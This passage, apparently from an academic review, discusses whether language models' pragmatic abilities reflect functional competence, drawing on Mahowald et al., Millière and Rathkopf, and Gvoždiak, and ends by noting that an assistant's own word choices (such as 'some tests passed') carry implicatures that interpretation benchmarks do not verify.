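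Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, take a position between these views. They distinguish formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language in the world. Working out a speaker's intention depends largely on functional competence, which draws on social reasoning and general knowledge. In people, the two competences depend on different parts of the brain. The language areas respond to sentences but not to arithmetic or to reasoning about what others think, and some people who have lost almost all language can still play chess and handle complex social situations.

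Mahowald and colleagues judged models to be close to people in formal competence in English but uneven in functional competence. They warn against inferring good thinking from good language, or bad language from bad thinking. The warning applies to tests that ask a model to explain a remark, because fluent writing can raise the score. Their judgement about functional competence is less secure now, because it is based on models no newer than GPT-4. Evidence that the brain separates the two kinds of competence also doesn't show that a model needs to. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to dismiss an ability just because it works differently from ours. They judge an ability by whether its method is general enough to handle new cases.

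Gvoždiak questions whether Grice's theory suits language models, because it assumes rational, cooperative participants, whereas a model's outputs follow the probabilities of words. He considers the Rational Speech Act framework a better fit because it treats interpretation as probabilistic. But that framework also describes a speaker who chooses her words to achieve a goal, so it keeps much of Grice's account. Also, in most of these tests the model only interprets what an imagined human speaker says. A theory of what people mean can therefore determine the right answer even if the model reaches it in some other way.

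The objection is stronger when the model is the speaker. If an assistant reports that some of the tests passed, a reader will probably infer that others failed, assuming the assistant would otherwise have written "all". That inference is safe only if the assistant chooses its words this way, and a high score for interpreting other people's remarks does not show that it does.
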